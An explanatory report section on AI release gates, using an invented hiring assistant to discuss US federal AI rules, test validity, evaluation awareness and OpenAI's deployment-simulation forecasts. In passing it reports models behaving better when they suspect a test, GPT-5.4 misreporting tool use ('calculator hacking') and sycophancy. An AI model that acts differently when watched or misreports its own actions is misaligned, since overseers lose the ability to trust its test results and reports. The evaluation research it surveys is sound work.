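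### AI used by federal agencies

US government agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use, prepare a plan to reduce the risks and complete an impact assessment. People must also oversee the system, and those affected must have a way to appeal.

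Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements. That makes the requirements blocking, but the memorandum sets no limit on attack success or selection rates. An agency could do all the required work, record a large difference between groups and decide that the benefits justify it. The previous memorandum, from 2024, specifically required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, but the new one has no separate requirement to do this.

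It allows an agency's chief AI officer to issue a written waiver of a requirement if meeting that requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

Government purchasing rules add political neutrality as another kind of fairness. A July 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A developer can therefore lose a federal contract because its model is politically biased, but the order sets no minimum score on a political bias test such as Anthropic's.

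## What a passed set of gates certifies

Suppose the hiring assistant's first version failed on fairness and its second on security, and the developer makes another repair. Version 3 produces 3 harmful completions in 1,000 requests and gives way to 6 of 500 attacks. In the paired test it shortlists 300 of the men's copies and 270 of the women's, a ratio of 0.90. It passes all three gates, and the strongest claim these results support is:

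> Version 3, in the configuration on file, met these three thresholds on these tests, scored by these methods, at this level of statistical confidence.

Each part of that sentence prevents a misreading. If the developer leaves out the configuration, a customer who rewrites the assistant's instructions may assume that the pass still applies. Without the thresholds, readers can't tell whether the limit on successful attacks was 3% or 30%. Without the scoring method, they can't ask whether the grader missed most of the harmful answers, as some of the judges in Gao's comparison did. Without the confidence level, no failures in 20 tests looks as good as no failures in 2,000, although the first result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% and the second only with rates up to about 0.15%.

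Leaving out "on these tests" misleads readers most, because it turns a result on a few thousand inputs into a general claim about safety, security and fairness.

### The margin behind a pass

Version 3 passed the fairness gate with a ratio well above the floor of 0.80, but it almost certainly still favours men. The two copies got different verdicts in 90 of the 1,000 pairs, and in 60 of those the man got the better verdict. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in only about 2 of every 1,000 tests.

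The margin also shows how much worse real use could be before the product exceeds its limit. If real attackers succeed twice as often as the test attacks did, version 3 goes from 1.2% to 2.4%, still under the 3% limit. A version that scored 2.8% in testing would also pass, but the same doubling would take it to 5.6%.

### Harms that no suite covers

Passing the gates gives no evidence about harms they don't test for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so the model's good results on other tests didn't show whether it was sycophantic. The hiring assistant's fairness suite only compares men with women, so the assistant could pass and still unfairly reject older applicants or people with disabilities.

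Good results on neighbouring tests don't fill the gap, as the weak link between privacy and most other scores in the *aiXamine* data suggests.

### Suites that measure something else

A suite can also have the right name and measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined it in 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark, and found that:

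- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% chose some of their questions because the data were easy to get.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

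A benchmark can work well even if its makers never argued for its validity, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The review also left out developers' private suites, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covered were about alignment. The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, a developer that picks a published benchmark for its gate can't assume somebody has already checked it.

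*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Convergent validity requires tests of the same quality to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires tests of different qualities to be distinguishable. The *aiXamine* fairness score does poorly on the first check, because GPT-5 did well on BBQ but lost most of its points for being willing to give opinions.

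*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a failure of the second kind in its own jailbreak grader. The grader flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks. On harmful prompts, its score equalled one minus the refusal rate to within 0.01. It was detecting whether the model had answered at all, so a security gate that used it would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The paper calls a finding of no successful attacks "what a broken safety evaluation returns by default", and adds that such a result gives nobody a reason to look for the fault. Grading answers to harmless prompts exposes the fault quickly.

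### Test inputs that differ from real use

Even a valid test can use unrepresentative inputs. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. The hiring assistant's developer could make the same mistake by testing with neat, well-formatted CVs, when real ones include scans, odd layouts and spelling errors.

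The wording of a test question can affect the result more than the choice of model. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied whether AI models disclose their identity when users ask. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. A test suite that uses only one style of question could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

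A test suite also becomes less representative over time as people tune models to it, which is the Goodhart problem. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, than on the originals. Deniz and colleagues warn that people can similarly inflate a model's scores on publicly available safety datasets by tailoring their use of the model to the known questions.

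### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to notice this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. This shows that the models register a difference, but not that they act on it.

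Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked at both questions in open models. They first asked 37 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. They then gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions:

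| Introduction to the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

Nayan and colleagues' experiment shows that framing can change a safety score a lot. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. They also conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, but their averages don't support that very well. Models became more careful when told about a grader, but they became at least as careful when told that the situation was real. Being told about a test is also different from noticing one.

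Other results are just as mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness of tests affected its safety, but the size and direction of the effect varied across models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the most worrying case, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. If its good behaviour partly depended on suspecting a test, a pass would overstate how well it behaves with real users.

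A developer can't settle this for its own model by citing the average effect in other models. It can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by sending the two copies of each application in separate sessions, and compare the results with the model's behaviour on real inputs.

### Forecasting behaviour by replaying conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to do that at OpenAI, on four models in the GPT-5 series. Their method has five steps:

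1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model in use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have fixed language-model graders count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
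5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, 11 covering harmful content and nine covering behaviour such as lying about tools. No category compared the treatment of different groups.

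The main test was a forecast of GPT-5.4's behaviour, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives six of the 20 results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
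| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate of lying about tools tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The last three forecasts got the direction of change wrong. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, 21 times the forecast rate.

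OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The simulation's best-known result is that it correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of harmful content would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54%. These figures cover only 13 changes across three releases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the usual test seven. A forum post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wrongly attributes them to GPT-5.4 alone. Three of the usual test's six misses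 were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the usual test in seven.

The researchers also registered a formal comparison in advance. If a forecast gives probability p to some misbehaviour, and graders find it in K of N replies, the forecast's penalty is:

penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

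A forecast gets a lower penalty when it gave the real count a higher probability. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), mainly because of the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It beat the estimates from the usual test on the nine categories where both existed (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

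Timing weakens the evidence a little further. The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not significantly beat either alternative. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures in the table come from this second set, which was blind but came too late to inform a release decision.

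Most of the large errors seem fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from real use, which means the simulated environment caused the difference. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to imitate. In a separate experiment on coding sessions, another language model simulated the tools. With access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, it produced sessions that a GPT-5.4 checker could not tell from real ones.

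The method largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. The step that searches for new problems would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, though this is a single case that the researchers checked afterwards.

Other limits remain even if the simulation improves. The same graders score the forecast and the real conversations, so a behaviour they can't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside red-teaming.

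A gate could use such a forecast, but it would need a wide margin. With a limit of 20 incidents per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily on calculator hacking and then exceeded the limit in deployment. For the hiring assistant, the developer could run last month's real applications through the candidate model and compare shortlisting rates. This would complement the paired test, which isolates the effect of a name but doesn't use a real mix of applicants.

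### Changes after release

A pass becomes weaker evidence over time, because the product and its users change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single released model than from one model to the next. Part of this weekly variation came from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions, which meant that the system being measured had changed.

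Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, so a growing gap between men and women on a shortlist probably would not trigger a revision.

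### One assistant, two release statements

The combining rule also affects what a developer can truthfully say. Take the first version of the hiring assistant, with 0.2% harmful completions, 1% successful attacks and a ratio of 0.75. If each failure rate is subtracted from 1, the three scores are 0.998, 0.990 and 0.750, and their mean is 0.913. A developer with an averaging rule and a bar of 0.85 releases it, and could write:

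> We released version 1 because its mean score for safety, security and fairness was 0.913, above our bar of 0.85. Our rule has no minimum for any single score. In a test with otherwise identical applications, version 1 shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women.

A developer with an all-must-pass rule on measured values blocks the same version, and could write:

> We did not release version 1. It met our limits for harmful completions and successful attacks, but its selection-rate ratio was 0.75, below our floor of 0.80. The 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81, so the true ratio might still meet the floor.

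The first developer can't truthfully say that version 1 "passed our fairness tests", because its rule had no fairness threshold to pass. It could claim high statistical confidence only about the mean, which is accurate to within about 0.02. Publishing the first sentence alone would mislead most readers, even though the sentence is true.

### A release record

A release record puts the full claim in one place. This one is for version 3, with invented dates and details:

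| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Version 3, with digital fingerprints of the weights, instructions, filter, tools and settings |
| Intended use | English-language applications for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every shortlist |
| Rule | All three gates must pass, on measured values |
| Thresholds | Set on 1 September 2026, before any testing |
| Safety suite | 3 harmful completions in 1,000 plain requests (0.3%), upper limit 0.93%, threshold 1% |
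| Security suite | 6 successes in 500 separately written attacks (1.2%), upper limit 2.7%, threshold 3% |
| Fairness suite | 300 men and 270 women from 1,000 pairs (ratio 0.90), lower limit 0.84, floor 0.80 |
| Scoring | Language-model judge for safety and security, with people checking every flagged answer and 200 others; a script for fairness |
| Report-only results | 22 refusals in 1,000 harmless requests |
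| Earlier failures | Version 1 on fairness (0.75); version 2 on security (4%) |
| Reruns | All three suites after each repair, with new questions |
| Waivers | None |
| Untested risks | Race, age and disability; other languages; attacks hidden in images; recruiters relying too heavily on the shortlist |
| Forecast to check | A ratio of at least 0.85 in a new paired test after three months |
| Retesting | Any change to the candidate; a new language or type of job; a new kind of successful attack; a missed forecast; six months since the last test |
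| Responsible | The person who signed the decision, and a reviewer from outside the team |

The upper and lower limits are at the 98.3% level instead of 95%, because the developer planned for up to three attempts and divided the 5% risk of false clearance among them. The row on earlier failures matters for the same reason, since a reader who saw only version 3's results would not know that it was the third attempt.

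The developer can publish everything in this table without revealing the attack prompts. The untested risks are probably the hardest entry to publish, because a competitor's sales team could quote them, but customers need that entry most when deciding what else to test.

### Gates, safety cases and audits

Some critics would not let gates decide a release at all. One alternative is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Another is an audit by people outside the company.

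The main complaint about gates is that passing them gives false assurance. Version 3 passed all three gates, but nobody has tested how it treats older applicants. With gates alone, the question might never come up. In a good safety case, the developer would have to explain why that gap is acceptable, and a critic could challenge the explanation. The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched on good scores, is a real example of false assurance.

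Supporters of fixed thresholds reply that people under commercial pressure can talk themselves into a release. The same update supports their view, because OpenAI launched it despite its expert testers' doubts. A floor of 0.80 blocks version 1 of the hiring assistant however persuasive the safety case for it is. Such a case would be easy to write, because recruiters make the final decision, the interval includes 0.80, and the product already in use might be worse.

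But a threshold resists pressure only if the people under pressure can't change it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI was tightening its controls and had paused a large training run, so a rewrite doesn't have to mean weaker rules. But a developer could also use a rewrite to loosen its rules, and outsiders will notice only if it publishes both versions. Developers under pressure can also leave the threshold alone and change which tests they run.

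Outside auditors have less to gain from a launch, but they depend on access. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour often comes from data that only its developer has. When its researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts that rough can still catch a large problem but can't confirm a narrow pass. Auditors also need the power to stop a release. In an early edition of its comparison, METR found that developers' policies expressed an intention to explore outside oversight, which is much weaker than giving an outsider a veto. New York City's hiring law doesn't give auditors a veto either.

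Gates miss harms that nobody listed, and arguments can be biased towards the answer the company wants. This is a reason to use both, but with unequal powers. A safety case or an audit could block a candidate that has passed every gate, but neither could release one that has failed a gate without a recorded waiver. Version 1 would then stay blocked however good the argument for it, and version 3 would have to wait until someone outside the team accepted the explanation for its untested risks. These rules would also wrongly block more candidates.
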